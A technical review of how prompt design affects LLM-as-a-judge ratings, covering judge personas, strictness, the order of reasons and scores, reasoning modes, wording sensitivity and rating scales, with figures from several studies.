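The ratings from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the five judges, changed least and kept the papers most nearly in the same order. These two judges were also the harshest under the standard prompt, so their ratings may have had less room to fall. The values of ρ somewhat overstate how well all five judges keep papers in order. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of twelve rewritten versions of each paper before calculating ρ, which removes much of the noise in a single review. They also chose papers from across the whole range of human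 ratings, and papers of very different quality are easier to keep in order.

The rewritten versions allow a harder test. Two models had rewritten every paper in twelve styles, including one with more assertive claims of novelty and one with more cautious claims, while trying to keep the science the same. Treating each style as a system gives twelve closely matched systems. Under the standard prompt, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring styles were only 0.54 points apart, on average across the judges and the two rewriting models.

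The styles' averages under the two prompts have a τ of 0.82, because 60 of the 66 pairs kept their order. All six reversals were among the twelve pairs less than 0.04 points apart under the standard prompt, so half of those close pairs changed order and none of the other 54 did. Some of the reversals may be noise, but not all of them were tiny. For example, papers that claimed a broader scope led those with more assertive novelty claims by 0.02 points under the standard prompt and trailed them by 0.12 under the strict one.

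### Strictness as a way to match human scores

Evaluators often give the judge a strict persona because LLM judges rate more generously than people do. Qin and colleagues found that this can bring the average rating close to the human average but does little to improve the order of the papers. The table shows six of their ten prompts.

| Prompt | Average above human reviewers | ρ with human reviewers |
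|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.33 | 0.423 |
| Domain expert | 1.36 | 0.415 |
| Critical | 0.75 | 0.403 |
| Reviewer and ethics guidelines | 1.40 | 0.399 |
| The same, plus selective Area Chair | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| Past scores, plus an order to lower each rating | 0.05 | 0.321 |

An Area Chair is the senior reviewer who recommends which papers a conference should accept. The Area Chair prompt also told the judge to choose the lower rating when undecided and made several other changes, so the drop from 1.40 to 0.20 is not the effect of the title alone. The last prompt told the judge to form a rating and then usually subtract about a point. Its average is close to the human average mostly because of that subtraction, and its ranking of the papers was the worst of all ten prompts.

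An evaluator can do the subtraction afterwards without disturbing the order. Taking 1.33 points off every score from the neutral prompt brings its average into line with the human reviewers and leaves ρ at 0.423. It also does slightly better on individual papers. The typical size of an error, as a root mean square, is

typical error = √(average error² + standard deviation of the errors²)

For the Area Chair prompt this is √(0.199² + 1.153²) = 1.17. For the neutral prompt it is 1.13 after the subtraction, because the average error is then zero and only the standard deviation remains. The evaluator needs some human ratings to find the number to subtract, but 50 papers would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of 1.13/√50, or 0.16 points.

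*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) recommends this kind of calibration for essay grading, using 30 to 100 essays that people have already scored. Twelve judges with the same prompt and no persona differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A "strict" persona therefore doesn't set the same standard for every judge, since each starts from a different level of severity. Calibration removed each judge's overall offset, but not its disagreements with human raters about individual essays.

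The nearly constant values of ρ in Qin and colleagues' results do not prove that the papers stayed in the same order, because they measure agreement with human reviewers and not between prompts. If two prompts correlate with the human ratings at a and b, the correlation between the prompts can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the neutral and critical prompts, a = 0.423 and b = 0.403, so that range runs from −0.66 to almost 1. The two prompts probably agree far better than the lower limit, but confirming this requires a direct comparison like the one by Li and colleagues.

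A strict persona can also affect some criteria more than others. Qin and colleagues' critical prompt barely changed ρ for the overall rating, but ρ fell from 0.348 to 0.229 for scientific soundness, which the judge rated from 1 to 4. The prompt emphasized missing evidence and overclaiming, and it may have pushed many papers down to the same low score on this short scale, leaving fewer distinctions between them.

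### Personas that simulate particular raters

Human raters differ among themselves, and some evaluators want a judge to reproduce that variety. Thomas and colleagues tried a simple way to do this by asking the model to simulate five raters, but this request had the worst effect of the five optional parts of their prompt. The model wrote the five scores one after another in a single answer, so the later ones could depend on the earlier ones. Averaging reduces noise when ratings are independent, but it can't remove a mistake that all five scores share.

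A more ambitious use of a persona is to estimate how a specific group would rate a system. Suppose a hospital wants to know how helpful its older patients would find a chatbot, but only has ratings from young crowd workers. It could give a judge the persona of an older patient and average the scores. But the hospital couldn't tell from those scores alone how well the judge imitates older patients.

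Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat persona ratings as imperfect evidence and correct them with human ratings. They first train a model to predict a human rating from the rater's characteristics, the text and the persona rating. They then apply it to the target group and adjust the result:

estimate = average prediction for the target group + average of [weight × (human rating − predicted rating)] over the human-rated sample

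The weight makes the human-rated sample resemble the target group. A rating counts for more if similar raters and texts are more common in the target group, or if similar raters often don't finish the task.

Suppose the average prediction for the patients is 3.8. Older people make up 20% of the human-rated sample and 60% of the patients, so their ratings get a weight of 60/20 = 3, and younger people's get 40/80 = 0.5. In the sample, the actual ratings are 0.6 points below the predictions for older raters and 0.2 below for younger ones. If everyone finished the task, the correction is

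0.2 × 3 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.44

and the estimate is 3.8 − 0.44 = 3.36. Without the weights, the correction would be only −0.28, because the sample contains so few older people.

"Doubly robust" means the estimate is sound if either the prediction model or the weights are good enough. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of rater and text, the differences in brackets average out to zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term equals the average prediction error in the target group, so adding it cancels that error. If both are poor, the estimate may not be sound.

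The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike in both groups. That assumption would fail if patients and crowd workers of the same age judged medical advice differently because of their experience of illness, which the data do not record. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on partly simulated versions of two datasets of human ratings, where they could control the sampling bias and the quality of the personas. Averaging the persona ratings alone gave confidence intervals that missed the true average too often. The corrected estimates stayed reliable under more sampling bias than estimates from existing methods did, but only up to a limit.

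### When a persona is worth adding

A neutral role is worth keeping when the evaluator wants to repeat an earlier study exactly, or to give the judge the same instructions as human raters. In a new prompt, it is better to use the space to explain what to rate. The evidence against neutral roles comes from a few models and phrasings, so a particular role might still help, but the evaluator should test whether it does on texts with human ratings.

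A severity instruction makes sense when the evaluation calls for a different standard. For example, an editor who will publish only summaries without factual errors should ask the judge to apply that rule. Writing the rule itself ("give 1 if the summary contains a fact that is not in the article") is clearer than calling the judge strict without defining strictness.

A strict prompt may also help when nearly every text gets a high score. In Li and colleagues' data, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring styles grew from 0.54 to 0.74 points under the strict prompt. A wider gap is useful only if the noise does not grow with it, so a pilot should compare the gap between systems with its standard error under both prompts. If the only problem is that the judge's average score is too high, subtracting a constant is safer.

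Simulated raters are worth using when the question is about a particular group and at least some human ratings are available to correct the simulated ones. The correction must be estimated separately for each system, because a persona may match the group's opinion of one system more closely than its opinion of another.

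## Deciding whether to ask for an explanation, and where to put it

An explanation request can change a rating in two ways. The judge reads the request before it rates the text, so the request can shift the rating just as a persona can. If the judge also writes its reasons before the rating, those reasons can shift it too. In their October 2023 follow-up paper, Chiang and Lee changed only the end of the prompt to compare four output formats that help separate these effects.

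| Format | End of the prompt | What the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the name of the quality | A number |
| Free text | A question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and the scale | Anything, but mostly just a number |
| Rate then explain | An instruction to start with "Rating:" and explain on the next line | A number, then reasons |
| Analyse then rate | An instruction to start with "Analysis:" and rate on the next line | Reasons, then a number |

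A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer therefore splits up differently in the two formats that include reasons:

rate then explain: P(answer) = P(rating | prompt) × P(reasons | prompt, rating)

analyse then rate: P(answer) = P(reasons | prompt) × P(rating | prompt, reasons)

When the judge gives its rating before its reasons, the rating does not depend on them. An evaluator could cut the answer off after the rating and get the same ratings for less money. The reasons only justify a rating already given, and even convincing ones don't show how the judge arrived at it.

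The order that counts is the one in which the judge writes its score and rationale, and this can easily differ from the order in the instructions. A judge prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output puts the score before the rationale. The caption correctly describes this as committing to a score first.

### How far the order moves the scores

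The request in the 2023 story experiment ("Please also explain your decision") didn't specify whether the explanation should come before or after the score, so the small shifts in ratings can't show the effect of order. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) varied the order directly. They had OpenAI models rate 25 sets of model-written dialogues, each with at least one flaw such as repetition or contradiction. The scale ran from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so higher scores are harsher. The table shows average scores over ten runs per set for three of the models.

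| Output | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 (1106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 | 5.34 | 7.54 |

Asking the older GPT-4 for reasons after the score made almost no difference, but asking for them before the score lowered its scores by about two points. With the newer GPT-4, asking for reasons raised scores by 0.8 to 0.95 points, and the order hardly mattered. The size of each effect therefore depends on the model.

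The effect of asking for reasons also depends on the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues included special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When they removed these rules and rated one set of dialogues again, most scores fell and the scores differed less between formats. Reasons may have made more difference with the rules because a judge that has just listed the issues can count them.

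Chen and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so we can't tell which order gives the more accurate score, 5.34 or 3.26.

### Agreement with human raters in the 2023 follow-up

Chiang and Lee did have human ratings. They used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) to rate two existing datasets. SummEval contains 100 news articles, each with summaries from 16 systems, and Topical-Chat contains 360 responses in conversations. They had ChatGPT rate every item 20 times at temperature 1 and averaged the ratings. The table shows Pearson's r with the human ratings on SummEval. The last row is their baseline, a version of G-Eval.

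| Format | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rate then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analyse then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |
| Score only, with generated steps (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |

Chiang and Lee also calculated Kendall's τ among the 16 summaries of each article and averaged it over the articles, which comes closer to measuring whether the judge puts the systems in the right order. For coherence, the average τ rose from 0.248 with score only to 0.476 with analyse then rate, a large improvement. Ignoring ties, the judge and the human raters put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order, so their agreement rose from about 62% to 74% of pairs.

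The gain was much smaller for the coherence of Topical-Chat responses, where r was 0.443 with score only and 0.477 with rate then explain. When Chiang and Lee calculated r within each conversation and averaged the results, rate then explain had a lower r than score only, 0.472 compared with 0.507. Free text had a higher r than both, about 0.52 by either calculation. Their guideline to always ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse is therefore a little stronger than their data support.

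It is odd that rate then explain helped, since the explanation comes too late to affect the number. Chiang and Lee guess that a model that has to justify its rating tends to choose one that is easy to justify, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to justify. That is possible, but their free-text results suggest that some of the gain may come from the changed prompt ending rather than from explaining. ChatGPT mostly answered the free-text prompt with a bare number, as it did under score only, yet r for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.460. They take this to mean that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it writes. But the free-text prompt also replaced the label "Coherence:" with a full question about how well the sentences fit together, and that question may account for some of the rise.

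### Evaluation steps written by the model

G-Eval uses the term "chain of thought" for a list of evaluation steps that the model writes before it sees any of the texts. The evaluator gives the model the task description and the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. The evaluator then pastes that list into the prompt for every text. For coherence, the steps are to identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The steps add instructions to the prompt, but they cannot contain reasons for a particular rating.

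Chiang and Lee found that the steps significantly raised r on three of the SummEval qualities and significantly lowered it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, the steps made little difference to three qualities and lowered r for groundedness, which is whether a response uses the fact supplied with it. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. The method is still in use. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) applies it to dialogue responses, and the first step in its prompt is to read the task definition and criteria carefully, which adds nothing to them.

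### Adding a persona to each format

Chiang and Lee also tested whether the advantage of explaining holds when the prompt includes a persona. Before the task description, they told ChatGPT to assume that it was a "professional and careful human evaluator", recruited and paid for the job. The table shows Pearson's r on SummEval without and with this persona.

| Quality | G-Eval | G-Eval, persona | Analyse then rate | Analyse then rate, persona |
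|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.450 | 0.308 | 0.635 | 0.589 |
| Consistency | 0.370 | 0.248 | 0.537 | 0.524 |
| Fluency | 0.319 | 0.265 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| Relevance | 0.403 | 0.345 | 0.444 | 0.416 |

The persona lowered agreement in all eight comparisons, and the drop was much larger for G-Eval. Some of the drop may come from averaging fewer ratings, since Chiang and Lee seem to have used only 5 per item with the persona and 20 without it. But they write that the results barely depend on the number of ratings once there are at least five.

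They claim the same robustness for rate then explain, but their four figures for it under this persona (0.526, 0.468, 0.414 and 0.485) are identical to those for a different experiment, with no persona and a temperature of 0.7. This is very unlikely to be chance and suggests a copying error, so for the hired-evaluator persona only the results for analyse then rate support the claim. The results for a second persona, a helpful and honest AI assistant, contain no such duplicate. With that persona, r for coherence was 0.596 in both formats with reasons and 0.325 for G-Eval.

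A persona that looks harmless with one output format can do more damage with another. An evaluator who has tested a persona on a judge that writes an analysis should test it again before asking the judge for only a score.

### What remained of the gain with later judges

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, repeated the comparison between G-Eval and analyse then rate with two newer judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, again averaging 20 ratings. On SummEval, the average advantage of analyse then rate was 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini and less than 0.01 with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.14 with ChatGPT in the earlier comparison. These figures are only roughly comparable because Wen and colleagues used Spearman's ρ within each article. Analyse then rate still did better on four of the five datasets with each judge. On the story dataset, ρ rose from 0.484 to 0.552 with GPT-4o-mini and from 0.441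 to 0.474 with Qwen2.5-14B.

These figures compare whole methods, and G-Eval also differs from analyse then rate in its generated steps. Wen and colleagues separately varied the explanation request by itself, as one of eight parts of a prompt, this time taking a single answer at temperature 0. Prompts with no explanation had the highest average correlation for both judges, but only by about 0.01 or less, and the effect varied by more than that between tasks. Chhun and colleagues likewise found that explanations had a negligible effect on story ratings.

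Clear criteria seem to provide much of the benefit that ChatGPT got from giving reasons. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o rate answers to a wide range of tasks with and without a rubric and a reference answer. The table shows how the average of five GPT-4o ratings per answer correlated with human ratings.

| Help in the prompt | Score only | Reasons first |
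|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Rubric | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Asking the judge for reasons made no difference when it had the rubric. When it had neither the rubric nor the reference answer, asking for reasons raised the correlation by 0.065, but adding the rubric and reference answer instead raised it by 0.242. A judge without a rubric has to work out what a good answer would contain, and writing reasons lets it do so.

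Asking for an explanation can also make a bad rubric more harmful. G-Eval's published prompt for fluency asked for a rating from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings (r) when ChatGPT analysed the text before rating it, probably because the analysis made it keep closely to the stated criteria. They rewrote the prompt before running their comparison.

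### How written reasons narrow the spread

Third, asking for reasons can narrow the spread of ratings a judge might give the same text. This makes the judge more consistent, but it can also remove information about which text is better. Suppose a judge gives summary A a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and gives summary B a 4 with probability 90% and a 5 with probability 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but A has the higher mean, 4.4 compared with 4.1. If the judge first writes reasons for a 4, the probability of a 4 may rise to 99% for both summaries, and then the means tie as well.

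Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the probabilities of the score tokens to measure how much a judge's score for a single text varies. On a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score was about 0.8 points without written reasons and 0.3 with them. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

They then tested how often each judge preferred the better of two responses in RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. The table shows accuracy in percent when they used the mean of the probabilities.

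| Judge | Pointwise, no reasons | Pointwise, reasons first | Pairwise, no reasons | Pairwise, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 69.7 |

Asking for reasons lowered accuracy for all four judges in pointwise rating but raised it for the three small judges in pairwise comparison. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts in one prompt is harder for a small model than rating one, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information.

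Whether reasons help can depend on how the evaluator reads the score. When Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o's most likely score instead of the mean, pointwise accuracy was 85.1% with reasons and 84.0% without, so reasons seem to help there. But accuracy was higher, at 88.0%, when they used the mean and GPT-4o gave no reasons.

At first sight this contradicts Chiang and Lee, whose averaged ratings improved when ChatGPT analysed the text first. The two studies averaged different things. The total variance of a judge's scores for one text has two parts:

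total variance = average variance within one analysis + variance between the mean scores of different analyses

Wang and colleagues generated only the most likely analysis for each judgment and looked at the spread of the score that followed it, so they measured variance within one analysis. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 analyses, so their average also reflected the differences between analyses. Suppose a judge writes a favourable analysis of a story half the time and always ends it with a 5, and otherwise writes a critical one and always ends it with a 3. The spread after any one analysis is zero, and a single run gives 3 or 5. The average of 20 runs will be close to 4, which is a fairer summary of the judge's uncertainty.

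Yamauchi and colleagues' results fit this account. With the rubric and reference answer in the prompt, averaging five sampled ratings instead of taking one at temperature 0 raised the correlation from 0.636 to 0.664 when the judge gave only a score, and from 0.635 to 0.666 when it gave reasons first. Averaging helped both formats about equally because every sample with reasons contained a new analysis. When the prompt had neither the rubric nor the reference answer, asking for reasons made the five ratings agree more with each other (Krippendorff's α rose from 0.833 to 0.896). Agreement with the human ratings also rose, so a narrower spread is not always harmful.

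Temperature also matters, because at a low temperature a score-only judge gives nearly the same number every time, so averaging its ratings adds little information. In Chiang and Lee's data, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduced G-Eval's r for coherence from 0.450 to 0.356, but reduced the r for analyse-then-rate only from 0.635 to 0.589. An evaluator who plans to average score-only ratings should keep the temperature near 1, or read the probabilities directly if the provider reveals them.

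### Judges that reason before they answer

Many current judges are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often in a part of the output that the user doesn't see. Even when such a judge shows only a score, it has already written a hidden analysis, so score only is closer to analyse then rate than it was in 2023. A visible explanation after the score can also draw on reasoning that influenced the score. Asking for the reasons first should therefore matter less, though the visible explanation may not match the hidden reasoning.

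Some models let the evaluator switch reasoning on or off without changing the prompt, which isolates the effect of reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen 3 models on pairwise comparisons from RewardBench. Reasoning raised each model's accuracy by about ten percentage points, averaged over four categories. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, including its results with a rubric instead of reasoning.

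| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Mathematics and coding | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning also raised the share of the judge's verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, from 83% to 91%. It took only 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation.

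This is the strongest case for reasoning, but it doesn't conflict much with Wang and colleagues' results, since their small judges also needed reasons in pairwise comparisons. The gain depends on the task, because a judge can check the steps in mathematics, while judging safety depends mostly on the policy, which a rubric supplies. The rubric beat reasoning on safety for the two larger models but not for the smallest, which did worse with the rubric than with the plain prompt.

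Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little, and sometimes it made the judge worse. In the cases they examined, reasoning did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Larger judges had less to gain because they were already more accurate without it. Even when judging correctness, extra room to reason does not always improve accuracy. Without a persona, four of the five judges in *SLMJURY* were less accurate with long verdicts than with short ones.

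Stronger judges may need only a little reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten reasoning models whether an answer matched the correct one and had them return only a verdict. They ran each model at low and medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points on average. About 2% of verdicts switched, rising to 13.5% on the 47 items where the judges disagreed most, but some of those might also have switched in identical reruns. The judges were also given the correct answer, so they had little to work out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend low effort, which seems right for checking answers against a key. They did not vary the effort when the judges rated sentiment and toxicity, so the advice may not carry over to open-ended rating.

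Disabling a model's reasoning mode doesn't always stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ordinary questions. With its reasoning mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Among the five models that allowed full disabling, a strict instruction to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on open-ended questions and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models complied more often on multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy stayed fairly stable. A rating from 1 to 5 resembles a multiple-choice question, so a score-only judge probably loses less than 15 points, but Lei and colleagues did not test judges. An evaluator who reports a score-only condition should check the raw outputs and token counts to confirm that the judge wrote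 only a score.

### Choosing a format

When a judge that doesn't reason internally rates style or general quality against a clear rubric, asking for only a score is a sensible default. A score takes few tokens, so the evaluator can collect several ratings per text and average them. If the judge has to verify something, such as a calculation, a piece of code or the facts in a summary, it should reason before it rates, either internally or in a visible analysis. Small models also need to give their reasons first when they make pairwise comparisons.

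A pilot should give each format the same number of ratings per text. Comparing one analysed rating with the mean of 20 score-only ratings would confuse the effect of the reasons with the effect of averaging. The pilot should also record the average score, the spread over repeated runs and the agreement with human raters separately, because a format can improve one and worsen another. If the analysed ratings are two points harsher but agree no better with human raters, the analysis has brought no benefit and the new scores no longer match earlier ones.

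Sometimes the evaluator wants explanations only for people to read, for example to find out why a system scored badly. It is safest to collect the scores first with a prompt that doesn't mention explanations, then show the judge its score in a second request and ask for reasons. Asking for explanations then can't change the scores, and the evaluator can make the second request only for the few texts that someone will read.

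## Choosing the wording, scale and rubric

An evaluator who has settled on a persona and an output format still has to word the question, choose a scale and write a rubric. A simple way to test the wording is to ask the same question in two ways and count how many verdicts change. This count includes the judge's own noise, since some verdicts would change even if the same wording were run twice.

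### Separating the wording from the noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues remove the noise by subtraction. The judge assesses every item four times, twice under each of two wordings, and then

wording effect = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rated 250 summaries for coherence. Its ratings agreed 73.6% of the time between the two wordings and 91.6% of the time when the same prompt was rerun. The reruns may have differed because it ran at its default temperature, while the other judges ran at 0. The wording effect is the difference between the two rates, 0.736 − 0.916 = −0.180, so rewording the prompt changed about 18 more ratings per hundred than rerunning it did.

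For a single item, let pₖ be the probability that the judge gives answer k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability under the second. Two runs agree when they give the same answer, so

agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

repeat agreement = ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²)

wording effect = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The true effect is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Two different prompts hardly ever do that, so showing that the effect is not zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead ask whether the loss is larger than 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

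Because the last line squares the change in probability, a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. Suppose rewording a yes-or-no question lowers a judge's share of "yes" answers from 70% to 50%. If the judge is noisy and its probabilities shift this way on every item, the effect is −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its share of "yes" can fall by 20 points only if at least 20% of the items flip, and the effect is −0.20 or worse. The share of "yes" falls equally for both judges, but the noisy one appears at least five times as stable.

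Before interpreting a wording effect, an evaluator should check repeat agreement, which is how often a judge gives the same rating when the same prompt is repeated. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had a wording effect of only −0.002 on coherence, but its ratings were unstable, differing about 37% of the time whether or not the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result when repeat agreement is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 judge-task combinations. Repeat agreement should also be measured with the software that will run the real evaluation. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, its ratings became much less repeatable, and its apparent wording effect on coherence shrank from −0.206 to −0.124.

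### Twenty-five judges under two wordings

The benchmark has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Each item is paired with two of the five short instructions for its task. One factuality prompt begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Is the following statement accurate?". None of the prompts includes a rubric. The table shows the wording effect averaged over the judges with high enough repeat agreement.

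| Task | Items | Answer | Average wording effect | Loss clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | −0.045 | No |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | −0.034 | No |

The last column depends on whether the judges are treated as independent. If all 25 were, the loss would be significant on every task. But seven of them come from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may well share a sensitivity too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues group the judges by vendor, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and only coherence and factuality remain significant. Preference narrowly misses because its p-value of 0.04 would pass in a single test but not after correcting for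 the four tasks tested.

Judges varied widely around these averages. On coherence, the effect ranged from −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.332 for Llama-3.1-8B. Model size did not reliably predict the effect. On factuality, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had effects of −0.060, −0.042 and −0.044. Someone choosing a judge therefore has to test the candidates, and detecting small effects takes many items. Even with 250 items, 13 of the 24 usable results on relevance were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they showed.

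Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of this benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the program, although the paper described them as coming from benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in pairwise comparisons, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality prompt asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly seemed to contradict itself. The earlier paper's conclusion that the task matters more than the judge was based on only three judges, all from Anthropic, and did not hold in the larger sample.

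The new version has a milder form of the same problem. There has been no independent confirmation that the paired prompts ask for the same judgment, and some pairs differ in how strictly they require a bare answer. Two of the five relevance prompts just ask for A or B, while the other three add "only" or "must". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged relevance, 33% of its answers were malformed under one wording and 12% under the other. Its wording effect of −0.158 on that task therefore reflects output format more than relevance.

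The benchmark measures single verdicts, so it cannot show whether a rewording would change the ranking of systems. A harsher wording could reduce agreement by 0.18 whether it lowered every system's ratings equally or mainly lowered one system's, but only the second could change the ranking.

### Rewording a comparison or a safety policy

Yagubyan tried two templates on ten of his questions, with two judges and 20 runs for each template. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or a quarter. Noise probably explains about one of these changes, since he estimates that the majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. But the second template also told the judge to work step by step, so the two were not really equivalent. He had also chosen pairs of similarly good answers, so a quarter is probably too high for ordinary comparisons.

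*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a larger test. The judge reads a record of what an AI agent did and decides whether the agent acted safely, using a written safety policy as the rubric. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect the verdict. They rearranged sentences, replaced words with synonyms, and moved exceptions from their rules into a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the meaning, scope and strictness of the original. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when the policy was rewritten, minus the percentage that changed between identical reruns.

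| Judge | Disagreement between reruns | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look much less stable, since each rewrite changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts. The subtraction may overcorrect for noisy judges. Weng and colleagues seem to compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of three runs, which is steadier than a single run, and then subtract the disagreement between single runs. That could produce a negative figure like the one for GPT-5.6-sol.

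Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. It changed 32% to 71% of them, all but one from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with "comparable strength". Their figures don't support this, because even the most disruptive harmless edit had less than a third of the lenient policy's smallest effect. These judges seem to respond strongly to a policy's content and slightly to its layout.

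Weng and colleagues' other main warning is that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that a harmless rewrite changed the verdict on a clear-cut case. This figure also needs a baseline, which would be about 30% if verdicts changed at random, because three of the five kinds of rewrite counted were harmless and about half of the cases were clear-cut (3/5 × 1/2). GPT-5.6-sol scored 31%, and they rate it "fragile" largely for that reason, although harmless rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did.

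A changed verdict is sometimes an improvement. In one of their examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge first called the agent unsafe, then called it safe when the exceptions were moved to the front. The judge was unreliable, because the exceptions had nothing to do with the case, but its second verdict was correct.

### The scale and its labels

Coherence was the only task in *JudgeSense* with a five-point scale, which leaves more room for inconsistent ratings than a choice between two answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much this matters by merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low". The average wording effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, so the number of points on the scale accounts for nearly three-fifths of it.

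This does not make a two-point scale safer for comparing averages. Most of the disagreements on the five-point scale were by a single point. If they all went in the same direction, a loss of 0.181 would move the average by about 0.18 points, which is 4.5% of the range from 1 to 5. After merging, the same judges could move the share of "high" ratings by 7.4 percentage points, which is 7.4% of its range. A two-point scale also hides any change that does not cross the dividing line, such as a drop from 5 to 4. It is the better choice when the decision has two outcomes, such as whether to publish a summary.

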